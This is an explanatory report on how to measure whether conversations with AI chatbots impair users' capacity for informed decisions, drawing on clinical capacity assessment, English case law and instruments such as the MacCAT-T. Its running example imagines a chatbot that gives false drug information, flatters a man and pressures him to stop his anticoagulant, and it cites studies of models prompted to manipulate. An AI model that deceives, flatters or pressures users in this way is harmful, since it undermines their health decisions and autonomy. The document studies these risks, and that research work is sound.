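# Measuring whether conversations with AI impair users' capacity for informed decisions

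## What decisional capacity is and why it is asked about AI users

Decisional capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Clinicians usually assess it when a patient accepts or refuses treatment, but it can also be in question for someone who has been talking to an AI system. Suppose a 68-year-old man takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily, because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He bruises easily and is tired of it. One evening he spends an hour asking a chatbot about the drug, and the next morning he stops taking it. A clinician assessing his capacity would ask whether he was able to make that decision when he made it.

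To find out, a clinician would ask how he came to decide, and set aside for the moment whether stopping was a good idea. The usual approach goes back to *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988), which drew four related skills from the legal standards for competence. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) turned these skills into bedside questions. The sample questions below adapt them to the man and his tablets.

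### The four abilities

Understanding means grasping the relevant facts, which include the benefits and risks of the treatment, of any alternative and of no treatment at all. A clinician can check this by asking the patient to explain the facts in his own words, for example with the question "What does this drug do for you, and what are its risks?" If he answers that the tablets make a stroke less likely and bleeding more likely, he understands the main facts. He doesn't have to share his doctor's view of them. According to *Decision Making Capacity*, a short guide for clinicians from the Palliative Care Network of Wisconsin, a patient only has to be able to repeat what the clinician explained.

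Appreciation is recognising that the facts apply to oneself. A clinician might test it by asking, "What do you believe will happen to you if you stay off the tablets?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with dementia and gangrenous feet. She could tell her surgeons that they wanted to amputate and that they thought she might die otherwise, but she also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood what they had told her but did not appreciate that it applied to her. The man would also lack appreciation if he could recite the stroke risk for people with a heartbeat like his but, because of a delusion, could not believe he was one of them.

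Some philosophers hold that appreciation also requires imagining what it would be like to live with each outcome. But most people are bad at forecasting their own feelings, so a standard that strict would disqualify many ordinary adults.

Reasoning means comparing the options in a way that connects to the choice. The clinician asks, "What makes stopping better for you than carrying on?" and listens for some weighing of consequences, perhaps bruises now against a stroke later. Writers on capacity mention consistency and the ability to draw conclusions from premises, but they mostly don't specify how good the weighing has to be, probably because most people would fail a demanding standard.

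Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four abilities. A clinician can check it by asking whether the person has decided and what the decision is. The man has more or less answered by stopping. If he repeatedly restarted and stopped again within days, a clinician might take the reversals as a sign of trouble with this ability.

It matters that clinicians ask these questions systematically. Appelbaum cites a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed about who was competent no more often than chance would predict. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Structured interviews standardize the assessment further by scoring each answer.

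### The working rules

Clinicians presume that an adult can decide, so they do not assess every patient's capacity. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Appelbaum would reserve a finding of incompetence for patients "at the very bottom of the performance curve". *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) reports that 54% of people with Alzheimer's disease, 26% of medical inpatients and 2.8% of healthy older adults lack capacity.

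Most chatbot users would presumably pass a clinical assessment of decisional capacity both before and after a conversation. Any effect of the conversation on their abilities will usually be smaller than the changes clinicians look for.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. Barstow and colleagues point out that a patient may be able to consent to a new medication but not to high-risk abdominal surgery. Another patient may be drowsy after one dose of medication and clear-headed before the next. General tests of mental function are therefore less favored now as tests of capacity. The Mini-Mental State Examination, which asks patients where they are and has them count back from 100 in sevens, measures orientation but does not assess the ability to make any particular decision. Because abilities can fluctuate, Appelbaum advises evaluating patients twice, at different times, where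 possible, before concluding that they cannot decide.

Another rule is that an unwise choice does not prove incapacity, so clinicians judge how a person decides rather than what they choose. The rule exists because doctors once tended to assume that a patient who refused beneficial treatment could not be thinking clearly, and overrode the refusal. A Jehovah's Witness who has the four abilities may refuse a blood transfusion, and a dialysis patient who has them but has no prospect of a transplant may prefer death to more dialysis.

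The philosophers Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argue instead that a choice can be irrational enough to show incompetence. Their example is a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, although it has helped her before and nothing else has worked. Her reasoning is consistent with what she currently cares about most, but Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, because most reasonable people would find the choice irrational given the harm. The usual reply is that reasonable people disagree about how much suffering is too much, and that a test built on their opinion would take decisions away from people with unusual values. Clinicians generally accept this reply. A study that only counted how many people stopped their medicine after talking to a chatbot would therefore not measure capacity, though the count would be of interest.

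A refusal can still be a reason to assess capacity. Barstow and colleagues' prompts for a formal assessment include an abrupt change in mental state, refusal of a clearly beneficial treatment, and agreement to a risky procedure without much thought about the risks. The man's sudden stop would probably count as one of these prompts.

In practice, clinicians require more ability when more is at stake, so they would hold the man to a higher standard over a drug that prevents strokes than over a skin cream. Appelbaum defends this "sliding scale" as sensible policy and as a fair description of what courts do. Critics object that a person's abilities do not change with the stakes. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry illustrates their point with a cook who gets nine omelettes out of ten right, whether breakfast or a place at chef school depends on it. The critics seem right about ability, but Appelbaum's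 policy still seems sensible because the stakes change how much risk of error other people will tolerate. A researcher can measure the ability without first settling how much of it a given decision requires.

### Competence, and the test in English law

Many clinicians distinguish competence, a legal status that a court determines, from capacity, a clinical judgement that the treating doctor makes, as Barstow and colleagues do. Appelbaum uses the words interchangeably, arguing that neither lawyers nor doctors keep to the distinction. Doctors' findings usually carry legal weight, since hospitals and courts would come to a halt if a judge had to see every patient whose capacity was in doubt. In Britain, "capacity" is itself the legal term.

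The consequences of an assessment matter more than the terms it uses. When a clinician or a court finds that a patient cannot make a decision, someone else makes it. A researcher who tests chatbot users could describe how well they decide after a conversation, but has no power to take away their right to decide.

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* in English law, a person is unable to make a decision if they lack any one of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it, or to communicate the decision. Retaining the information for a short period can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and of not deciding. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, and this help includes explaining the information in simple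 language or with pictures. A chatbot that puts a drug leaflet into plain words might well be providing this kind of help.

The two lists overlap without quite matching:

| Four-abilities model | *Mental Capacity Act 2005* |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Understand the information |
| No separate ability | Retain the information |
| Appreciation | No separate criterion |
| Reasoning | Use or weigh the information |
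| Expressing a choice | Communicate the decision |

The Act's drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation" because they expected complications, but judges brought the idea back. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,416 passages from 131 published judgments in England and Wales in which a judge or an expert witness explained why someone had or lacked capacity. The ability to appreciate was the most common explanation, in 41% of passages. It appeared in 42% of the passages that dealt with "understand" and 45% of those that dealt with "use or weigh". So "understanding" in an English judgment sometimes means grasping a fact and sometimes means believing that it applies to oneself. Anyone who borrows the statutory wording for a questionnaire has to decide which of the two to score.

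Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also sets a condition that is absent from Appelbaum's four criteria. A person lacks capacity only if their inability to make a decision results from a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A healthy man who weighed his options badly because a chatbot had confused him would probably not meet that condition, so he would have capacity under English law. Appelbaum's criteria are easier to apply to chatbot users partly because they describe what a person can do, whatever the cause.

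### The other conditions of consent

Capacity is one of three conditions Appelbaum gives for valid consent. The person must also have adequate information and choose voluntarily, without controlling influence by others. Some lists have four conditions because they count understanding separately from capacity, but the content is much the same.

Keeping the conditions apart takes some care even in court. Kane and colleagues found that some judges cited a person's vulnerability to outside influence as a reason for incapacity. The researchers dropped that category from their results because its relation to the separate legal doctrine of undue influence was too complicated.

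In a hospital, the doctor supplies the information. Appelbaum tells examiners to confirm that the patient has received it before they test anything, if necessary by listening while the doctor explains the treatment again. The man with the tablets got at least some of his information from a chatbot, with no examiner present. If he never mentions strokes, he may have failed to understand, or the chatbot may never have brought them up. It may also have pressed him to stop. A single conversation can affect all three conditions at once, and his decision alone would not show which had failed.

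### Why the question arises now

Conversations like his are now common. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, which cites Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products. About half of American adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

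Health is the best-documented use. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people asking ChatGPT healthcare questions every day (*AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. A quarter of them used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful.

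These surveys asked about health, so they do not count people who ask a chatbot about a pension or a marriage. Kikuchi and colleagues did ask for opinions on a related use, and 39% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who turn to them out of loneliness, while 19% thought the reverse. The idea of capacity already applies to decisions outside health. Of the 131 judgments that Kane and colleagues read, 26 concerned property and financial affairs, 24 contact with other people and 8 marriage.

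Perhaps the biggest change is in who is present when people make decisions. A doctor informally assesses capacity at every appointment by talking to the patient, and notices when something is off. A chatbot user may skip the appointment. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025. Among people who had asked an AI tool about health in the previous 30 days, 46% had used one to understand a medicine's side effects, and 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of what the AI told them. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, from early 2026, found that 16% of American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Only 42% of those users followed up with a mental health professional.

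## Defining impairment: weaker abilities, false information or pressure

The man who stopped his anticoagulant after an evening talking with a chatbot may have decided badly, and the conversation could have caused that in three ways. The chatbot may have given him false information, left him less able to use information of any kind, or pressured him until he gave in.

Suppose the AI told the patient that the drug stops working after a year. He believed it and concluded that he was bruising for no benefit. He can repeat what he read, apply it to himself and reason from it to his choice, so his abilities are working normally and only the information is wrong.

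Or suppose that the AI gave the patient only correct facts, but its answers ran on for pages of trial results and exceptions. If he can't say the next morning what the drug is for, his understanding has weakened. If he can still recite the stroke risk, but an hour of compliments about how fit he sounds has left him sure that he won't have a stroke, his appreciation has weakened.

Pressure can make a person's decision involuntary while leaving their capacity intact. A man may know what his tablets do, accept that he needs them and privately prefer to keep taking them. But he has talked to a chatbot every night since his wife died, it keeps urging him to stop taking them, and he doesn't want to fall out with it.

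A single case can involve weaker abilities, false information and pressure. *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity* (Ariyo, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes G, a 94-year-old woman with dementia whose case reached an English court in 2014. The local authority suspected that her carers were hiding from her how much help she could get at home and exaggerating the risk that she would end up in a care home. The judge found that their threats left her "almost paralysed" at times. A social worker blamed the carers' influence for her inability to decide, while a psychiatrist blamed the dementia. The judge preferred the psychiatrist's evidence.

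### Separating the causes

A researcher can try to undo the possible causes of impairment one at a time, first by supplying correct information and then by taking the AI away, and check after each step whether the user's decision-making recovers.

The interview begins with the chat still open. The man says the drug does nothing for him. The interviewer explains in plain words what it does and what its risks are, then repeats the capacity questions. If he can now describe the stroke risk, accept that it applies to him and weigh it against the bruises, he had only lacked information. If he can't restate what he just heard, or can't see how it applies to him, the problem is probably his abilities. He may also answer well and say he would rather stay on the tablets, but still plan to stop because the chatbot is urging him to. The interviewer then closes the chat, waits a while and asks again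 in private. If he changes his mind at that point, it suggests he was under pressure.

| Cause | Once he has correct information | Once the AI has gone |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Answers improve and the choice may change | Little further change |
| Weaker abilities | Answers stay poor | Answers may recover with time |
| Pressure | Answers were already good and the choice stays the same | The choice may change |

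Both steps have precedents in capacity law. The official Code of Practice tells assessors to give the person the relevant information before testing their understanding of it. The judge in the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025) added that the person does not have to work out which information is relevant. So if the man never mentions strokes because the chatbot never did, he hasn't yet failed a test of understanding.

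Ariyo and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a judge tried to remove the influence on a young man with a learning disability and a brain injury, who was unusually entangled with his mother. The judge delayed her ruling for family therapy, in case he could regain capacity once the relationship improved. Four sessions made no notable difference, and the judge ruled that he lacked capacity to decide about his care. The therapist had warned that such a relationship doesn't change in a few weeks, so the therapy may have been too short.

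A chatbot's influence might also outlast the chat. McWilliams, Ariyo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 44 professionals for *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*. One social worker recalled a woman who still didn't want to stop seeing a man suspected of coercing her, even though she was already living away from him and he was making no contact. If the man with the tablets sticks to his choice after a week without the chatbot, he may have made it freely, or the pressure may still be affecting him.

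Even correct information may not inform a person's decision, because the person may not believe it. English judges used to treat disbelief as a failure to understand, but the Court of Appeal rejected that rule in 2024. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* quotes the case at length. Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with an incurable mitochondrial disease, refused to accept that she was close to death and wanted to try an experimental treatment abroad. A psychiatrist thought her beliefs were false but not delusional, since they matched the views of people she loved and trusted. The first judge held that she could not weigh information she did not believe. The Court of Appeal held that disbelief may be evidence of incapacity but does not establish it on its own.

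An interviewer could ask someone who trusts a chatbot over his doctor what the doctor thinks, why the doctor thinks it, and why he disagrees. If he can answer all three questions but keeps a false belief after being corrected, that is weak evidence that his decision-making ability is damaged.

### A causal definition

The recovery test helps to sort causes. It does not give the size of a conversation's effect, which is the difference between a person's ability score for a decision after the conversation and the score they would have had under a stated comparison:

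E(d, c) = A(d, chat) − A(d, c)

Here A is the score on one of the four abilities, d is the decision and c is the comparison, such as reading a leaflet. If E is negative, the conversation impaired that ability for that decision, relative to that comparison. A researcher has to calculate E separately for each ability, because a chat could easily improve understanding while weakening appreciation.

Once a person has talked to a chatbot, nobody can observe how they would have scored at that moment without the conversation. Researchers can instead randomly assign many people to the chatbot or to a comparison condition and subtract one group's average score from the other's. This estimates the average effect, but not how much any one person gained or lost.

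The choice of comparison can reverse the answer. Suppose that chatbot users score 7 out of 10 for understanding. The other scores here are also invented:

| Comparison | Score under the comparison | Effect of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 | +3 |
| Web search | 6 | +1 |
| Leaflet | 8 | −1 |
| Pharmacist | 9 | −2 |

Whether a conversation helped or harmed people depends on what they would otherwise have done. Comparing a chatbot with no advice makes it look good, since almost any accurate information improves the understanding of people who knew little to begin with. Comparing it with a leaflet containing the same facts isolates the effect of the conversation itself. Web search is probably closest to what many people would do without a chatbot. A human adviser is the right comparison for people who skip an appointment because of what an AI told them, although human advisers also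 make mistakes and pressure people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. Others turned over information cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one side as well. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of a slanted conversation relative to slanted reading. This unusual comparison suits a study of manipulation, but it does not show how a conversation compares with neutral information. The experiments also measured changes in belief and behaviour, not ability.

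The European Union's ban on manipulative AI has a similar causal structure. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the ban as requiring that a system appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that they make a decision they "would not have otherwise made". The phrase does not specify what they would have been doing otherwise. The ban also requires actual or likely significant harm, whereas a person's ability can decline without anyone being harmed.

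### The mind-or-brain requirement

The effects of a conversation with an AI would not count as impairment under English law, because the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires a cause in the mind or brain. The Court of Appeal applied this requirement strictly in *PC and NC v City of York Council* (2013), holding that the impairment must cause the inability to decide, and that an inability merely "referable to" it is not enough. The Act also covers only people who are unable to make a decision, not those who score slightly lower on a test after a conversation.

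A conversation might itself disturb the mind, for example if someone has barely slept during a week of talking to a chatbot. The Act covers temporary disturbances, and the Court of Appeal confirmed in the Thirumalesh case that nobody needs a formal diagnosis. One lawyer whom McWilliams and colleagues interviewed wondered whether coercive control could count as a disturbance, "Because actually I'm not thinking straight, am I?" But if every bad influence that worked counted as a disturbance of the mind, the requirement would be meaningless.

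Judges have nevertheless had to deal with influence. Ariyo and colleagues screened 152 judgments from England and Wales and found 20 in which a named person's influence was relevant to someone's capacity. They sorted 54 statements from those judgments into five types, though a few statements fitted none of them. The right-hand column below gives an imagined example of each type in the man's case.

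| Type of influence | Statements | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to keep an independent view | 15 | He means to take the tablets until he opens the chat |
| Narrowed perspective | 12 | He can think about his bruises but not about next year |
| Valuing or depending on the relationship | 12 | He stops so as not to displease it |
| General suggestibility | 6 | He agrees with whoever spoke to him last |
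| Denying facts about the influencer | 6 | He won't accept that it makes mistakes |

The closest case to his concerned a young man with severe epilepsy and a mild learning disability. He and his mother had decided that he should stop taking his epilepsy medicine, and his condition got worse. The judge relied heavily on how the young man's relationship with his mother narrowed his view of the future, but stressed that he lacked capacity only because his own impairments also contributed.

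In a 2010 case, a judge accepted that a woman with a learning disability understood what she needed to know about contraception, but found that she could not weigh it because of extreme pressure from her husband. Ariyo and colleagues call the judgment legally incoherent because the judge never settled whether her disability or her husband caused this inability. Since 2013 judges have generally tried to separate the effects of disability from those of pressure, but some have found it impossible. One wrote of a woman's disability and the coercion she faced that "Both exist together". Singapore's Court of Appeal, applying nearly the same statute, allows a person's circumstances to count as a cause alongside the impairment.

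In two of the 20 cases there was no clear report of a current impairment, and both people had capacity. One was Mr Meyers, a blind 97-year-old who wanted to go home to live with a son suspected of neglecting him. The judge thought their relationship was so intense that Mr Meyers could not make a truly informed decision. To protect him, the judge used the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a power outside the Act that covers vulnerable adults who have capacity. He ruled that Mr Meyers could go home but that his son could not live there.

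These judgments are weak evidence about how influence works. Judges publish only a small share of their decisions, probably the more complicated ones, and the researchers classified legal explanations rather than measuring anyone's abilities. Judges and witnesses linked influence to the ability to "use or weigh" information 22 times, to understanding four times and to retaining information twice (some statements counted more than once), but never clearly to communicating a choice. These counts still suggest that a study that scored only understanding could miss most of what worried these courts.

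Researchers can use the legal test's questions about whether a person can make a decision without also asking why they can't, because judges treat the two separately. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court held that judges must first ask whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment is the cause. Mrs Justice Theis applied this order in the *CT* case. The earlier judge had required a man with a brain injury to understand and weigh the effects of his own impairments. Theis found this circular because it risked everyone with an impairment being found incapable.

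Without the label, a researcher has no reason to limit the study to people with a disorder. But even the lowest score is not a finding of legal incapacity.

### Bad outcomes and changed minds

A person can also end up with a result they never wanted without losing any ability. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own or their actions don't fit their values. In one of its examples, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates their position. They are disempowered even though they have lost no capacity, since they could have written a faithful comment themselves.

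By this definition, the man who believed a false claim about his tablets was also disempowered, even though he reasoned well. Conversely, a man who can no longer explain his treatment might keep taking it out of habit and have a good outcome despite his weakened ability. Researchers therefore can't use regret or bad results in place of an ability score.

A change of mind is an even poorer substitute, because good advice also changes minds. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. A chatbot would be persuading the man if it compared his stroke risk with his bleeding risk and recommended staying on the tablets, but manipulating him if it exploited his loneliness or invented a scandal about the manufacturer. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special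 case of manipulation, but they treat coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, as separate.

The European guidelines similarly distinguish "lawful persuasion" from prohibited practices. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to qualify as lawful persuasion if it works transparently, supports free and informed consent and complies with the law.

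Although manipulation by definition bypasses reasoning, it does not always show up as impairment. Manipulation describes how the AI behaved, while impairment describes what the user can do afterwards. A manipulative attempt may fail, or it may persuade someone who can still explain the facts well to an interviewer. An honest chatbot can also confuse someone by giving answers that are too long. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. A researcher therefore has to record the chatbot's conduct and the user's abilities separately, and would need a further measure, such as a scale for undue influence, to detect pressure.

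### Testing with and without the AI

The causal definition leaves open whether the man may use the chatbot while he answers the interviewer's questions. Capacity law gives a reason to let him, because it entitles people to all practicable help with a decision, and the chatbot may be part of that help. In *A Local Authority v JB*, the Supreme Court said that a challenge to someone's capacity fails if the challenger cannot show that the person had such help. Testing the man without the chatbot might understate his capacity.

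Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, extend this argument. They argue that people rarely make important decisions alone. Someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, and nobody thinks this makes the decision less their own. They also consider whether patients who rely on AI will lose the ability to process medical information by themselves, which they call "autonomy atrophy". They reply that Socrates had a similar worry about writing, and that some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if people decide better with the technology than they did before.

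This argument is persuasive for the system they propose, a clinically validated consent tool with a doctor who reviews the conversation and checks consent at the end. The man had a general chatbot and no doctor. Accepting the loss of a skill also makes sense only while the support is available and reliable, and he might not have his phone in an ambulance.

Testing users while they can consult the chatbot also has a practical problem. If a user reads answers off the screen, the interviewer is scoring the chatbot's answers. One remedy is to let users consult the chatbot first, then have them explain the decision in their own words without it. The interview should follow soon afterwards, because a long delay would make it a memory test.

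A harder problem is that the chatbot is the source of both the support and the suspected influence. Ariyo and colleagues point out that people who need a lot of support tend to depend on whoever provides it, which makes undue influence more likely. Most of the professionals McWilliams and colleagues interviewed thought it obvious that they should see a person alone if they suspected influence. But taking the chatbot away might both relieve the man of pressure and deprive him of help, which would have opposite effects on his answers.

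Testing users with the chatbot and then without it would help, provided that the comparison group is also tested with its leaflet and then without it. If chatbot users do worse than leaflet readers only once both groups have put their aids away, they may have relied on the chatbot instead of learning the facts. If they do worse even with the chatbot open, it is hard to call it support. Different choices alone would not show that the chatbot had steered users, because help that works should change some decisions, as Allen and colleagues note. They suggest checking instead whether patients can explain their choice in terms of their own values and whether they stand by it when they reconsider.

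## Choosing an instrument

To measure how far a conversation changed someone's understanding, appreciation or reasoning, researchers need a way to score each one. Capacity instruments are structured interviews or questionnaires that test some or all of the four abilities. Clinicians mostly use them with people who have dementia, psychosis or another serious illness. Most chatbot users are healthy, so an instrument that works well on a ward might give nearly all of them full marks, which is called a ceiling effect. If chatbot users and leaflet readers all score at the maximum, researchers can't detect a difference between the two groups.

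### The MacCAT-T interview

The most widely used instrument is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a 15- to 20-minute interview about a treatment decision, usually the patient's own. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (Mather, Ece and colleagues, 2025) found 64 articles from 2018 to 2023 that measured people's ability to make healthcare decisions, and 22 of them used the MacCAT-T.

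The interviewer first prepares a disclosure, the information the patient will hear about the options. For the man who stopped his anticoagulant, it would cover his irregular heartbeat, the drug, its benefits and risks, and what might happen without it. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* (2021), Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues wrote a disclosure for 76 people in Japan who were about to start a dementia drug. It contained five facts about the disease, four about the drug, two benefits and two side effects.

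The interviewer explains the facts and asks the patient to put them into his own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the interviewer can explain it once more and let him try again. The interviewer then tests appreciation by asking whether the patient has any reason to doubt the diagnosis and whether the treatment might benefit him. To test reasoning, the interviewer asks why he prefers one option to the other and how it would affect his everyday life. Finally, the patient states his choice.

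An adequate answer earns 2 points, a partly adequate one 1 and an inadequate one 0. The table below gives invented answers and scores for the man after a chatbot has spent an hour telling him how fit he sounds.

| Subscale | What earns points (up to 2 each) | His answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Restating the facts about the condition, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | He explains everything correctly | 6 of 6 |
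| Appreciation | Accepting the diagnosis; accepting that treatment might help | He accepts the diagnosis but says a man as fit as he is has nothing to gain | 2 to 4 of 4 |
| Reasoning | Naming consequences; comparing options; foreseeing effects on daily life; choosing consistently | He compares bruises with strokes but can't say how either choice would affect his daily life | 6 of 8 |
| Expressing a choice | Stating a clear choice | He is staying off the tablets | 2 of 2 |

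Appreciation is hard to score in a man who overestimates his fitness because an AI flattered him. Moye, Karel and colleagues' *Assessment of the Capacity to Consent to Treatment (ACCT)* (2007) describes an earlier MacArthur instrument in which raters gave low marks only when a patient's disbelief rested on grossly distorted or delusional premises. This man isn't deluded, so a rater who followed that rule would probably give him full marks, and the study would miss the effect of the flattery.

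The MacCAT-T has no total score and no official cut-off below which a person counts as impaired. Clinicians weigh the four scores together with whatever else they know about the patient. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* that a total would be hard to interpret, because one very low score might be enough to show that a patient lacks capacity. Some researchers have proposed their own cut-offs. A researcher who only compares the average scores of two groups doesn't need a cut-off, but still has to keep the four abilities separate.

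### Scores near the maximum

*The MacCAT-T* (Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi, 1997) first tested the interview on 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also affects mood, and 40 matched people in the community who had no mental illness. The patients did significantly worse on understanding and reasoning, although many did as well as the community group. Patients with disorganised thinking, hallucinations or disorientation tended to score lower.

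Even these patients often scored close to the maximum. In the distribution reprinted by Bilanakis and colleagues, 78% had full marks for appreciation and a third scored above 5 out of 6 for understanding. Among Bilanakis and colleagues' own 39 psychiatric inpatients in Greece, only 38.5% had full marks for appreciation. They suggest the share was lower because they interviewed patients within 72 hours of admission, whereas the 1997 patients had been in hospital for about four days on average and may have started to improve.

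The subscale for expressing a choice leaves even less room for scores to differ. Kato and colleagues' patients, who all had Alzheimer's disease, averaged 1.8 out of 2 on it, so it would probably add almost no information in a study of healthy chatbot users.

A test of understanding is easier to adapt to healthy adults, because the researcher decides how hard the disclosure is. Kato and colleagues made theirs easier by including only the more common and important risks. A study of healthy adults could make it harder by using a text as long as a real drug leaflet. Moye and colleagues report that healthy adults remember and comprehend far less consent information than one might assume, so a realistic leaflet may be hard enough. The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test, which checks how well people understand a short essay about consent, comes in three levels of reading difficulty. Keppeler, Jabat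 and colleagues (2026), in *Translation and validation of a German version*, tested a German translation of it on people with and without psychiatric illness.

It is harder to do the same for appreciation, which rests on two questions and four points.

### Agreement between raters

Trained raters usually agree on MacCAT-T scores. In the 1997 study, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 people from the community. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, a summary sheet, reports their intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, as 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Bilanakis and colleagues' three psychiatrists reached at least 0.96 on all four.

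Raters might agree less in a study of chatbot users than they did in the Greek study. There, one psychiatrist interviewed each patient and the other two scored a recording. All three judged the same answers, so the figures don't show whether another interviewer would have drawn out better or worse ones. Intraclass correlations also tend to be high when the people scored differ a lot, as psychiatric patients do. Among healthy adults with similar scores, the same small disagreements between raters would produce a lower correlation.

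Getting raters to agree also takes preparation. Before Kato and colleagues began their study, five psychologists separately scored recordings of nine pilot interviews, discussed where their scores differed and wrote a scoring manual.

The disclosure is another possible source of inconsistency, since two researchers could write quite different ones for the same drug. To try to prevent this for a new class of Alzheimer's drugs, Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*, surveyed 21 experts in two rounds about what a patient should understand. The experts agreed on 85% of the features, 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks. A chatbot study could ask a few clinicians what its own disclosure should cover.

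### Instruments for research consent

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) adapts the interview to decisions about joining a study. It has 21 items and takes about 20 minutes, according to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*. Thirteen of the items test understanding, so the understanding scale has a maximum of 26 points instead of 6. The appreciation questions deal with how research differs from ordinary care. An interviewer might ask whether the person thinks they were invited to join the study mainly for their own benefit.

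The longer scale still has a ceiling effect. When researchers first tried the MacCAT-CR with depressed patients, 26 women averaged 23.3 out of 26 for understanding, and none scored below 20. When the women repeated the interview eight to ten weeks later, their reasoning scores were essentially unrelated to their first ones (correlation −0.15). The researchers thought this was probably because many women gave shorter answers the second time. Researchers who interview chatbot users before and after a conversation could run into the same problem.

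The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) assesses people's capacity to decide whether to join a study. It has ten questions and takes less than five minutes. Gillies, Duthie and colleagues (2018), in *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, count four questions on understanding, five on appreciation and one on reasoning. Each answer earns 0 to 2 points, which, unlike MacCAT-T scores, are added into a total. The usual cut-off is 14.5 out of 20. Raters need less expertise because the lead researchers decide in advance how to score each answer. *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder* describes a trial in Botswana in which trained staff with a bachelor's degree can give the UBACC.

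The UBACC is probably too easy for healthy adults. Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, gave it to 130 older people with cognitive impairment, and the 92 with mild impairment averaged 17.9 out of 20. Only one question, about whether the study might "not have any benefit" to them, had more wrong answers than right ones. Just 12% answered it correctly, perhaps because the negative wording confused them and not because they lacked the ability the question was supposed to test.

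Researchers can replace questions that don't fit their study. In *Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process*, a South African genetics team dropped a question about who would pay for injuries and added one about storing cells.

### The Aid to Capacity Evaluation

The Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) is an interview about a patient's actual treatment decision and reflects the legal standards of Ontario, Canada. Moye and colleagues list seven areas it covers. The interviewer checks whether the patient understands the medical problem, the proposed treatment, the alternatives and the option of refusing, and whether he can foresee the consequences of accepting and of refusing. The seventh area is whether hallucinations, delusions or depression substantially explain his decision.

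The questions about refusal suit the man with the tablets, because he has in effect refused treatment. The seventh area, the ACE's nearest equivalent to appreciation, suits him less well because he could pass it while badly underestimating his risk of a stroke.

### Giving everyone the same decision

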